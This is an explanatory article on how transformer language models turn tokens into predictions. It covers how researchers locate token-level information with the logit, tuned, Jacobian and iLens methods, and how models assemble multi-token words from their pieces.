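# Locating and editing token-level information in transformer language models

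## How a transformer turns tokens into a prediction

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Most large ones are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Given a passage, a transformer language model computes the probability that each item in a fixed vocabulary comes next. To generate text, it selects an item, appends it to the passage and runs again. Everything the model has learned is stored in its weights, which are numbers arranged in matrices. Training sets these numbers through many small adjustments that improve the predictions, and programmers don't choose them. It is therefore not obvious where in the weights a given fact is stored, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, or which weights to change to alter it. Researchers who study token-level information try to answer both questions, and their methods depend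 on how the model turns text into a prediction.

### From text to a sum of vectors

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (often words or parts of words) and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

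The model then looks up each token's row in a learned table, W_E, which has one row of d numbers per vocabulary token. This row is the token's input embedding. In the largest model of the family that Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) introduces, d is 5,120 and the vocabulary has about 131,000 tokens. The lookup ignores context, so "bank" receives the same vector in "river bank" and "bank loan", and later layers have to distinguish the two meanings.

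Those layers come in blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Each layer computes an output and adds it to the vector already at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers read from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and write to it by adding a vector. The hidden state is the stream's value at one position after a given layer.

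Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads. At position i, a head compares a query vector with a key vector from every position j up to and including i, and turns the results into weights a_ij that add up to 1. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the head's output as the sum of a_ij · W_OV x_j over those positions, where x_j is the (normalized) hidden state at j and W_OV is a matrix belonging to the head. In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the model makes its prediction at the final "of", and information about "Eiffel" can reach that position only through attention.

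A feed-forward layer works on each position separately:

FF(x) = W_out g(W_in x)

The input matrix W_in compares x with one stored pattern per neuron, and the nonlinearity g sets most of the negative results to zero or close to it, giving the neuron activations. Each activation multiplies one column of the feed-forward output matrix W_out, and the layer's output is the sum of these scaled columns, which is why many researchers treat feed-forward layers as memories. The largest Ministral 3 model has 16,384 neurons in each such layer. Like many current models, it multiplies the activations by a second set of numbers, called a gate, before applying W_out, but the output is still a sum of scaled columns.

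Since every layer only adds, the last hidden state h is a plain sum:

h = e + δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_L

Here e is the input embedding of the token at that position, and each δ is the output of one attention or feed-forward layer. González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026) derive this form in *Depth Memory* by unrolling the update x_l = x_(l−1) + δ_l from the first layer to the last. For a model with 40 blocks, the sum has 81 terms, one for the embedding and 80 for the layer outputs.

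Some recent models modify the plain sum. The 1.6-trillion-parameter model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) widens the residual stream into several parallel copies and mixes them at every layer, using matrices computed from the current input. Attention Residuals, the method behind *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), give each layer a learned weighted mixture of all earlier outputs. In both designs, a layer's output is still added into later states, but its coefficient depends on the prompt instead of being fixed at 1. Most of the models in which researchers have located and edited facts are older and use the plain sum.

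### From the last hidden state to probabilities

Two formulas turn h into a prediction:

z = W_U · norm(h)

p = softmax(z)

The final normalization, norm, fixes the scale of the vector. The common version, RMSNorm, divides h by its root mean square r (the square root of the average squared coordinate) and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. These weights are the same for every prompt, so one can fold them into the next matrix. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates first.

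W_U is the output projection, or unembedding. It has one row w_t for each vocabulary token t, and the token's logit z_t is the inner product of w_t with the normalized state. A token scores high when the state points in the same direction as w_t. The logit lens applies W_U to states from earlier layers, which is possible because the calculation doesn't require the state to come from the last layer.

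Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens:

| Token | Logit | Probability | Logit plus 5 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 0.665 | 7 | 0.665 |
| London | 1 | 0.245 | 6 | 0.245 |
| Rome | 0 | 0.090 | 5 | 0.090 |

Adding 5 to every logit multiplies each exponential, and therefore their sum, by e⁵, about 148. This factor cancels when each exponential is divided by the sum, so the probabilities don't change. A lemma in *AutoTool* (2025) proves the converse, that two sets of logits give identical probabilities only if they differ by a constant.

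Only the differences between logits therefore affect the prediction. The difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, so *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) uses logit differences to measure what a component contributes. In the table, the gap of 1 between Paris and London makes Paris about 2.7 times as probable as London, whatever the other logits are. A change to the hidden state can also raise the logit of "Paris" a great deal without changing any probabilities, if it raises all the other logits by the same amount.

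### Direct and indirect paths to the logits

Putting the sum for h into the formula for z, with the learned weight folded into W_U, gives

z = (W_U e + W_U δ_1 + W_U δ_2 + … + W_U δ_L) / r

The output projection applies to each term separately. Layer 12's contribution to the logit of "Paris" is the inner product of δ_12 with the output vector of "Paris", divided by r. This is the layer's direct path to the logits. Every other layer has one, and so does the embedding. Elhage and colleagues point out that the embedding's term, W_U e, involves no other position, so it can only help predict which token tends to follow the current one, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

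Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, applied this decomposition to models of three to four billion parameters that had to label sentences with invented words. The contributions of all heads and feed-forward layers summed to within 0.05 nats of the model's own logit (a nat is a unit of log-probability equal to a factor of about 2.7 in probability). No head contributed more than 0.2 nats directly, so an answer with a lead of 1.3 nats needed at least seven heads.

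The division by r complicates this picture, because r depends on all the terms together. In a two-dimensional example, let e = (1, 0), δ_1 = (0, 5) and δ_2 = (0, 2), and let the output vector of "Paris" be (0, 1). Then h = (1, 7), r = 5, and the logit of "Paris" is 1.4, of which δ_2 supplies 0.4. Deleting δ_2 changes the state to (1, 5) and reduces r to about 3.61, so the logit becomes 1.387. It falls by only 0.013, although the apparent contribution of δ_2 was 0.4. Using two dimensions exaggerates the effect, but the additive account is exact only while one holds r fixed at its value from the original run, as *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) does explicitly.

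A layer's output also reaches the logits indirectly, because every later layer receives it as part of its input. Ferrando and colleagues expand a stripped-down case that shows both routes at once. Take a model without normalization whose two layers merely multiply their input by a matrix, A and then B. After the first layer the state is e + Ae. The second layer adds B(e + Ae), and the logits are

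z = W_U e + W_U Ae + W_U Be + W_U BAe

The first layer's output, Ae, appears in two of these terms. It goes directly to the output projection in W_U Ae, and it passes through the second layer first in W_U BAe.

Real layers are nonlinear, so their indirect effects do not simply multiply out. If someone adds a vector v to the hidden state halfway up the network, the last hidden state will contain both v and the altered outputs of every later layer, because each of those layers received a different input. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* uses this point to argue that the stream's additive form does not guarantee that additive interventions have predictable results. Only the last step, from the final normalized state to the logits, is linear, so whether an earlier intervention behaves predictably has to be tested empirically.

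A component can affect the output more through later layers than it does directly. In DeepMind's Chinchilla model, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* identifies 45 heads and feed-forward layers whose direct effects recover almost all of the performance on multiple-choice questions, as well as a component that has most of its effect through later heads. Gao and Gao describe an early signal that indicates whether any label has occurred twice in the prompt. The signal changes where later heads attend, and those heads supply the label. The right way to measure influence therefore depends on which route is being studied. An ordinary derivative of the output with respect to an early activation combines both routes, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) modifies the derivative to isolate direct effects, which can skip many layers in a residual stream.

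### Singular directions

A direction is a unit vector in the space of hidden states, and W_U does not treat all directions alike. Movement along some of them shifts the logits a lot, and movement along others hardly shifts them. Singular value decomposition makes this precise. It splits any matrix W into separate channels, each with an input direction, an output pattern and a gain:

W = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns v_i of V are the singular directions, which are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space. Σ holds a singular value σ_i ≥ 0 for each, and the columns u_i of U are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. Wx is the sum of the u_i, each multiplied by σ_i and by the component of x along v_i. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) decomposes GPT-2's output projection in this way. The projection maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits, so it has at most 768 channels.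 A unit step along v_i moves the vector of logits by a distance of σ_i, so a step along a direction with singular value 50 moves it 100 times as far as the same step along a direction with singular value 0.5.

Some of that movement may be a shift common to all tokens, which does not affect the softmax probabilities. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) therefore removes this shift by subtracting the average row of W_U from every row. After this centring, σ_i² equals the sum over all tokens of (w_t · v_i)², which measures how widely the tokens' output vectors spread along v_i. Every token counts equally in that sum, however rare it is or implausible in context. A singular value thus measures the total movement of the logits per unit step, but not whether the hidden states of real text vary along that direction or whether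 the movement separates the few tokens competing to come next.

### Tied and untied embeddings

A transformer has two tables with one vector per token, W_E at the input and W_U at the output. Models with tied embeddings use the same matrix for both, while untied models learn the two separately. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) traces tying to two 2017 papers, which showed that sharing the matrix improved recurrent networks and reduced the number of parameters. GPT-2 and Gemma tie their embeddings, but Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 do not. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 291 open-weight model repositories and found 101 with tied embeddings and 190 with untied ones.

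Whether a model ties its embeddings depends largely on its size. In the smallest Ministral 3 model, one embedding table has 131,000 × 3,072, or about 400 million, parameters, a large share of the model's three billion. Mistral ties the embeddings in that model but not in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions. Qwen3 models likewise have tied embeddings up to 4 billion parameters and untied embeddings from 8 billion.

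An input vector has to give later layers useful information, while an output vector has to pick out the states after which its token should come next. Elhage and colleagues warn that the name "unembedding" is misleading, since there is no reason to expect W_U to undo W_E. In the untied models of *Representational Capacity* (2026), which learn the two tables separately, the input and output vectors of the same token are largely orthogonal. In a tied model, which uses the same vectors for both, the direct-path term W_U e gives the highest score to the token the model has just read if the token vectors have similar lengths. The layers in between have to outweigh this score to predict a different token.

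Liu and colleagues found that the input and output tables can hold quite different amounts of information about a token. If a token never occurs in the training text, its input vector receives no corrections, and weight decay shrinks it towards zero. Its output vector is still corrected at every step, because softmax compares all tokens each time. In 67 of the 190 untied repositories, they found usable tokens whose input vectors were close to zero, and most of the tokens they sampled still had output vectors of normal length. None of the tied models had such tokens. In a tied model, editing a token's output vector also changes its input vector.

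### What "the information is here" can mean

A researcher who says a word or fact is "in layer 20" may mean that it can be read there, typically because a probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states) can recover "Paris" from the state after layer 20. A stronger meaning is that the model uses the information from there. To test this, researchers intervene on the state during a run, for instance by removing the information or swapping in the state from another prompt, and check whether the prediction changes accordingly. A third possible meaning is that changing layer 20 changes the model's behaviour, for example that editing its weights makes the model answer "Rome" from then on.

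Either of these properties can occur without the other. A vector stays in the residual stream until some layer cancels it, so a probe may find "Paris" at a point where no later layer uses it and the output projection barely amplifies it. A component may also be indispensable because it controls where later heads attend, even though a probe for the answer finds nothing in it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) are both named for this difference between the information that is present and the information the model uses.

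Whether a model uses a layer to produce an answer is also distinct from whether editing that layer can change the answer, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examines how well one predicts the other. An edit can force a new answer through a layer that the model didn't use to produce the old one, because anything a layer adds to the residual stream has a direct path to the logits. And when several layers each supply part of the evidence for "Paris", editing one of them may not change the answer, even though the model was using that layer.

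## Reading tokens out of intermediate layers

The logit lens applies the output projection to a state from an earlier layer. For the hidden state h_l after layer l, it computes

LogitLens(h_l) = W_U · norm(h_l)

with the model's own final normalization. The method needs no training. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe it as a deletion: the logit lens sets the outputs of all later layers to zero. It gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped after layer l.

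### One prompt, layer by layer

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, applied the lens to GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 blocks. Their prompt gives "Paris" as the capital of France and then asks for the capital of Poland. At the last position, where the model predicts the answer, neither "Poland" nor "Warsaw" rises in the ranking for the first several layers. By layer 18 the top token is "Poland", and it is still on top after the attention layer of block 19. After the feed-forward layer of the same block adds its output, "Warsaw" becomes the top token and remains so through the last layer.

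The same crossing appeared in most of the models tested, which ranged from 124 million to 176 billion parameters, usually about two thirds of the way through the network. The tests included only prompts that the model answered correctly.

The method comes from the blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), which applied it to the 48-layer version of GPT-2 with the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as input. The earliest layers often produced nonsense. Later layers produced words of the right part of speech or register, and the middle layers often produced a fair guess that the remaining layers refined. For example, after the fragment "aut", an intermediate layer favoured "oreceptor", but the model's final prediction was "oregressive".

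The input disappeared faster than nostalgebraist expected. GPT-2 ties its input and output embeddings, so the lens returns roughly the input token when applied before the first layer. After a single layer, the distribution already resembled the final output more than the input. nostalgebraist first concluded that the model discards its input almost at once, but softened this in an addendum after readers' comments, because many input tokens still ranked in the hundreds or low thousands out of about 50,000. In another test, the text repeated a phrase containing "plasma", and the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers. The model must have carried information about the first "plasma" through the earlier layers in a form that the lens did not bring to the top.

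### Why the logit lens can mislead

The lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in layer 12 as in the last layer. nostalgebraist argued that this should roughly hold because each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, and because weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones. Neither reason guarantees it. Suppose the output vector of "Paris" is (0, 1), the state halfway up is (1, 0), and a later layer adds (−1, 1) whenever it receives that state. The halfway state determines that the model will answer "Paris", but the lens gives "Paris" a logit of 0 there.

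Belrose and colleagues found such drift in trained models. They compared how hidden states vary at different layers, and the patterns differed more between layers that were farther apart, often with a sharp change at the last layer. On a sample passage, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. The lens can therefore show a prediction of the next token in one model but the current token in another.

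Normalization also adds error, because intermediate states often have a few coordinates far larger than the rest. If a state has 100 coordinates of size 1, normalization divides each by 1. If one coordinate grows to 100, the divisor rises to about 10 and the other 99 coordinates shrink tenfold. The logits then depend largely on that one coordinate, even if later layers would have reduced it.

The lens also leaves out the vectors that later layers add. These are not zero on average, so omitting them shifts every state the same way, and the lens gives certain tokens too much probability whatever the prompt. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predictions over a body of text and compared them with the model's averaged final predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the same measure gave a difference of 0.0068 bits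 between the final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters.

The lens is riskier still on the output of a single component. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, studied capital-city prompts in GPT-2 small. Projected to the vocabulary, the output of the layer-10 feed-forward layer shows neither the country nor the capital, yet adding it turns the state towards the capital. With invented numbers, and the normalization held fixed, it is easy to see how both can be true:

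| Token | Logit before | Layer's contribution | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Warsaw | 5 | +2 | 7 |
| the | −2 | +4 | 2 |

Read alone, this layer seems to promote "the", but its effect is to put "Warsaw" ahead of "Poland".

Other components mainly produce output for later layers to use. The signal that Gao and Gao traced, for example, changes where later heads attend and need not resemble any token's output vector. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, therefore warns that a layer may contain the answer even if its logit-lens score is poor.

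### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy is to fit a correction for each layer:

TunedLens(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

The matrix A_l maps the coordinates of layer l to those of the last layer, and the vector b_l stands in for the average output of the layers that the lens skips. Training keeps the model's weights frozen, starts with A_l as the identity, and adjusts A_l and b_l to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's own final distribution on the same text. Because the target is the model's prediction, not the correct next word, training does not push the lens to learn facts that the model lacks.

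The correction removed most of the bias and predicted the final output better at every depth. Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the tuned lens depends on the same directions as the model. At layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, they found the directions that most affected the lens's output, replaced the state's component along each with its average, and ran the remaining layers. The sizes of the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model.

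The tuned lens cannot separate what a state contains now from what the model will predict later, because it is trained only to predict the model's output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying Mars. The tuned lens gives "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. The logit lens gives word fragments up to about 58%, then "Mars" followed by "red". The tuned lens predicts the answer better, but the intermediate step, "Mars", appears only at lower ranks. In the first third of the network, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from b_l, a term that is the same for every prompt.

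Gurnee and colleagues propose a different correction, the Jacobian lens. They compute how a small change to the state at layer l changes the final states at the same and later positions, average these derivatives over a thousand prompts, and use the resulting matrix in place of A_l. The lens is therefore fitted to average effects on the output, not to predictions. In six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, the Jacobian lens recovered the concept most often and the tuned lens least often. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the Jacobian lens can output only single tokens, although many concepts take several, and that its readings are noisy in early layers. Both limits also apply to the logit and tuned lenses.

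### Projecting single feed-forward vectors

One can also apply W_U to the weights, without running a prompt. The inner product of a feed-forward output matrix's column v with each token's output vector w_t gives a score for every token. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) used these scores to interpret individual neurons. If a neuron with activation m adds m·v to the state, it adds m w_t · v to token t's logit, ignoring normalization. The weights fix the ranking of tokens by w_t · v, and the prompt affects only m.

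They drew 10 random columns per layer from two models: 120 from the 12-layer GPT-2 and 160 from WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students in language processing looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens of each column and recorded any pattern that covered at least four of them. One GPT-2 column promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi", and another promotes "which", "whose" and "whom". The students found an average of 1.1 patterns per column in GPT-2 and 1.5 in WikiLM, against about 0.5 for random vectors with the same mean and spread.

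The percentages that Geva and colleagues report are shares of tokens, not of columns:

| Share of top-30 tokens that fit a pattern | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Single columns of the output matrix | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole feed-forward outputs | 11.8% | 19.7% |

The first and last rows leave out patterns of stopwords and punctuation. The random vectors provide a needed baseline, since people find patterns in arbitrary lists too and the threshold of four tokens out of 30 is low. In WikiLM, though, every pattern in the random lists consisted of names, which make up much of that model's vocabulary. In GPT-2, 24.9% of the real columns' top tokens fitted a pattern of meaning, compared with 4% for the random vectors. Many columns therefore promote recognizable groups of tokens, but most of the top tokens in GPT-2 fitted no pattern. Whole outputs, which sum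 thousands of columns, are harder to interpret than individual columns, in line with what Lv and colleagues found in layer 10.

Geva and colleagues also tested whether the columns affect the output as their tokens suggest. They picked 10 GPT-2 columns that promote words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixed their activations at a high value. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, but the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. These columns can therefore steer the output, though the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-2 normally uses them to avoid toxic language.

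### iLens: running one state through the remaining layers

All of these lenses replace the later layers with a single matrix or skip them entirely. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the later layers and cuts off the rest of the prompt. It takes the hidden state at one position and layer and continues the model's run from there, but blocks attention to every other position. Each head then attends to that position with a weight of exactly 1, so its output is W_OV times the position's own normalized state. Feed-forward layers, normalization and residual additions work as usual. The output token can therefore depend on the prompt only through the chosen state.

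Late layers push states towards the next token, which can obscure an intermediate concept, so iLens scales down what they add. By default, the scaling starts at 80% of the model's depth and falls linearly to 1% at the end. When the chosen state comes from the last layer, no layers remain, so iLens is identical to the logit lens.

The comparison used five text tasks in which the model has to form a known concept on the way to its answer, such as the correct spelling of a misspelt word or the middle step of a two-step question. The figures below are the percentage of cases in which the concept was among the top ten tokens, averaged over all layers and then over the five tasks. Patchscopes, an older method, copies a state into a second prompt and lets the model continue from there.

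| Model | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | Patchscopes | iLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.2 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.6 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 | 9.4 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| Gemma3-12B | 23.0 | 18.5 | 19.5 | 27.9 |
| OLMo3-7B | 16.3 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 28.2 |

On average, iLens beat the logit lens by 5 to 12 points in these models, and it usually found the concept in earlier layers. But the logit lens did better on the multilingual task in three of the five models, and the Jacobian lens did best on the two-step questions in two. The gap between iLens and the logit lens was much larger for images. In Qwen3-VL-8B, iLens recovered objects, colours and other visual concepts in 54.7% of cases, compared with 21.1% for the logit lens. Banayeeanzade and colleagues left out the tuned lens because they considered its training objective unsuited to finding intermediate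 concepts.

iLens can recover an answer that the state does not yet contain, because the remaining layers can compute it. If the state at layer 5 represents "France" and later feed-forward layers turn "France" into "Paris", iLens may output "Paris" at layer 5 although no earlier layer has retrieved it. This result shows what the model can derive from the state alone, but recovering an answer at an earlier layer is not necessarily more accurate. Isolation also makes the heads operate under conditions that are rare in normal use, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting states may differ from ordinary ones.

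### From a readable token to a used one

A successful readout shows that a token can be decoded from a particular state with a particular method. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) examined questions that models got wrong and found that the right token was still readable with the logit lens in 23.2% to 41.8% of these failures, depending on the model. A tuned lens and a trained probe gave broadly similar rates, but the three methods agreed only partly on which failures were readable, so the result for a given failure can depend on the method. In these cases the right answer was decodable even though the model gave another one, and an old answer can similarly remain readable after an edit.

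Only an intervention can show that the model uses a token read out of an intermediate layer. *Sparse Readout Prism*, a 2026 method that breaks logit-lens scores into features instead of tokens, leaves interventions to future work. Studies that did intervene have found that the information a probe or lens can read is not always the information the model uses. In vision transformers that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* found that probes read the count well from the final-layer states of the objects, but swapping those states left the prediction unchanged. Swapping middle-layer states did change the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count from them. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a similar result in language models, where vectors that induce a task can work without being readable through the logit lens.

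*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared directions from different readers in one model, Minerva-7B, on prompts where the model suppressed a true answer. Removing a direction taken directly from the output projection restored the true token in 12 of 25 prompts, and removing the Jacobian lens's direction restored it in 13. Removing a direction from a trained probe, fitted where falsehood was easiest to read, changed the output in only 3 prompts, no more than a control with an unrelated token. But on two-step questions in larger models, Gurnee and colleagues found that removing Jacobian-lens directions changed the output about twice as much as removing logit-lens directions. The Minerva test used only 25 prompts and one model, so it could easily have missed such a difference.

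Merullo and colleagues ran a similar test on the Poland example. They saved the feed-forward output that had turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and inserted it while GPT-2 Medium was processing a meaningless text that kept repeating "table mug free China". "Beijing" became the top token, even though the text didn't mention capitals. Across all the countries they tried, the right capital became the top token in 21.3% of cases, and the insertion had no real effect in about 37%. To get good results, they also had to replace the outputs of several feed-forward layers, from 18 to 23. The saved vector evidently carries something like "give the capital", as the readout suggested, but the lens had made it look as if layer 19 alone produced the switch. Causal tracing studies the same problem using the original prompt, by corrupting the input and restoring one internal state at a time.

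## How tokens become words, and where form and meaning separate

To recall a fact about something, a model needs a vector that represents it, but the input table W_E has no row for a word that the tokenizer splits. Meta's Llama-2-7b receives "northeastern" as four tokens, "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which relates to north or east. The model has to build a vector for the word from the vectors for its pieces, a process researchers call detokenization.

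Tokenizers split words according to frequency, not meaning. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) note that the same tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four. For real words, a model can learn during training what a sequence of tokens means as a whole. For invented words, the tokens are the main clue to meaning that the form provides. In an example from *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the made-up Italian word "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", a real diminutive ending, but splits "silargloipe" into four fragments that suggest no meaning.

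Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of a word is the first position with access to all the word's pieces. At "Space", the model usually can't predict whether "Needle" or "Jam" will follow. Most studies of detokenization therefore examine the hidden state at the last token.

### An inner lexicon

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) first tested whether Llama-2-7b separates words from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A classifier then labelled each sequence by comparing its hidden state with the four most similar states in the training data. It was right 89% of the time at layer 13 when it used the last token's state, but only 61% of the time with the second-to-last token's state, so the result is not explained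 just by certain tokens often occurring together. The words it misclassified as nonwords were often rare, such as "Unitarianism".

Kaplan and colleagues next tried to identify the word from the last token's hidden state. For words that have their own token, they split the word into several tokens (such as "ca" and "ts" for "cats") or introduced a typo, then compared the last token's state with every row of the input embedding matrix W_E. This is the logit lens with W_E in place of W_U, because the target is the current word, not the next one. Words that always span several tokens have no row in W_E, so they used Patchscopes, inserting the last token's state into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word twice.

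| Words | Recovered at the best layer | Recovered at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| One token, split by force | over 80% | 93.2% |
| One token, with a typo | about 40% | 66% |
| Several tokens | 64% | 77.4% |

The model never repeated the remaining 22.6% of the multi-token words, whichever layer the state came from. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from what they call the model's inner lexicon, a store of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. But a state could also represent a word in a form that doesn't work when inserted at the input, so the failures may reflect the limits of Patchscopes rather than gaps in the lexicon.

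To find where the whole-word vectors come from, Kaplan and colleagues looked for feed-forward outputs that already decoded to the full word. In words such as "eating", split into "eat" and "ing", they set these outputs to zero, which affected about 5% of the layers. Recovery of the full word fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random feed-forward outputs barely changed it. Some of this drop is expected because they used the same lens to choose the outputs and to measure recovery. A second experiment avoids this problem by measuring the model's answers. When country names were split in two, Llama-2-7b named the right capital in 88% of cases. This fell to 74% when they deleted random feed-forward outputs and to 41% when they deleted the ones that decoded to the country name.

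The recovered vectors also work as new vocabulary entries. Kaplan and colleagues mapped them into the input and output tables, trained two small correction matrices and left the rest of the model frozen. On Wikipedia text, the model's next-token accuracy was 51.9%, against 52.2% with the original vocabulary. The new entries reduced the number of tokens needed to encode the text by 10.5% to 14.5% across three datasets.

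As the whole word becomes readable from the hidden state, its individual tokens become harder to read. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to name the current token and its neighbours from a single hidden state in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, even for the current token. Other tokens showed no such drop. This suggests that the vector for "Star Wars" overwrites the vectors for "Star" and "Wars". However, the drop is a poor way to list a model's lexicon. On 500 Wikipedia articles, it picked out about 1,800 sequences in Llama-2-7b. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but they covered under 2% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences were words or names.

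### How "po" and "or" become "poor"

These results locate the whole word in a range of layers without showing which component contributes what. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separate the components with pairs of words. They start from words that have their own token, which gives them a reference: the hidden state that the model computes for the intact word. They then force a split and measure canonicity, the cosine similarity between the two states at layer 30 of Llama-2-7b's 32. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

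Some splits change the model's predictions much more than others. After "ad" + "vanced", the model predicts much the same continuations as after "advanced". After "advance" + "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began "draft" or "diet". The model's top prediction matched its top prediction for the intact word in 78% of cases in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and in 24% of cases in the lowest fifth.

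Each pair has one successful and one failed split that share a token. Busigin and Pinter copied a single component's output at the last token from the successful run into the failed one, let the failed run finish, and measured how far its state had moved towards the successful word. They repeated this for more than 6,000 pairs of each type. They number layers from zero, so Layer 1 is the second block.

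| Shared token | Successful split | Failed split | Gap closed by attention, Layer 1 | Gap closed by feed-forward, Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | po + or (0.91) | err + or (0.48) | 53% | at most 28% |
| First | fo + lder (0.94) | fo + od (0.51) | 1% | 53% |

These numbers are interpretable because the words in each pair share a token. "Poor" and "error" both end in the token "or", so any difference at that position must have come from the earlier token through attention. "Folder" and "food" begin with the same token, "fo", and the attention output at the second token is nearly identical in both runs (an average cosine similarity of 0.95). The feed-forward layer produces the difference between these two words by combining the same information from "fo" with a different second token.

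When "poor" is split into "po" and "or", a few attention heads in Layer 1 at "or" read from "po" and add a small vector. Three of the 32 heads contribute most of it, and copying their outputs together closes 39% of the gap. Their vectors hardly resemble the embedding of the intact word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, so attention has not yet produced "poor". The feed-forward layer of the same block then combines this weak signal with the vector for "or". Deleting that layer's output lowers canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, and deleting the feed-forward output of Layer 0 lowers it by a similar amount. Beyond Layer 3, deleting any one feed-forward output makes little difference.

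Two controls support this account. The same attention patch on ordinary word pairs, such as "the cat" and "a cat", closed only 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. The patch also raised the share of failed splits that matched the intact word's top prediction from 3.5% to 27.6%, while a vector from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9%. Successful splits matched in 60.4% of cases, so the one vector supplies a good part, but far from all, of what a failed split lacks.

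Busigin and Pinter also multiplied the Layer 1 feed-forward output by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly up to a factor of 1 and then declined, and they conclude that the layer does not fetch a stored word in one step. The experiment doesn't settle this, because it scales the vector after the layer has computed it, and a vector fetched whole from memory would also enter the residual stream in proportion to the factor. Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon that combines several vectors, so the two accounts are more similar than they seem.

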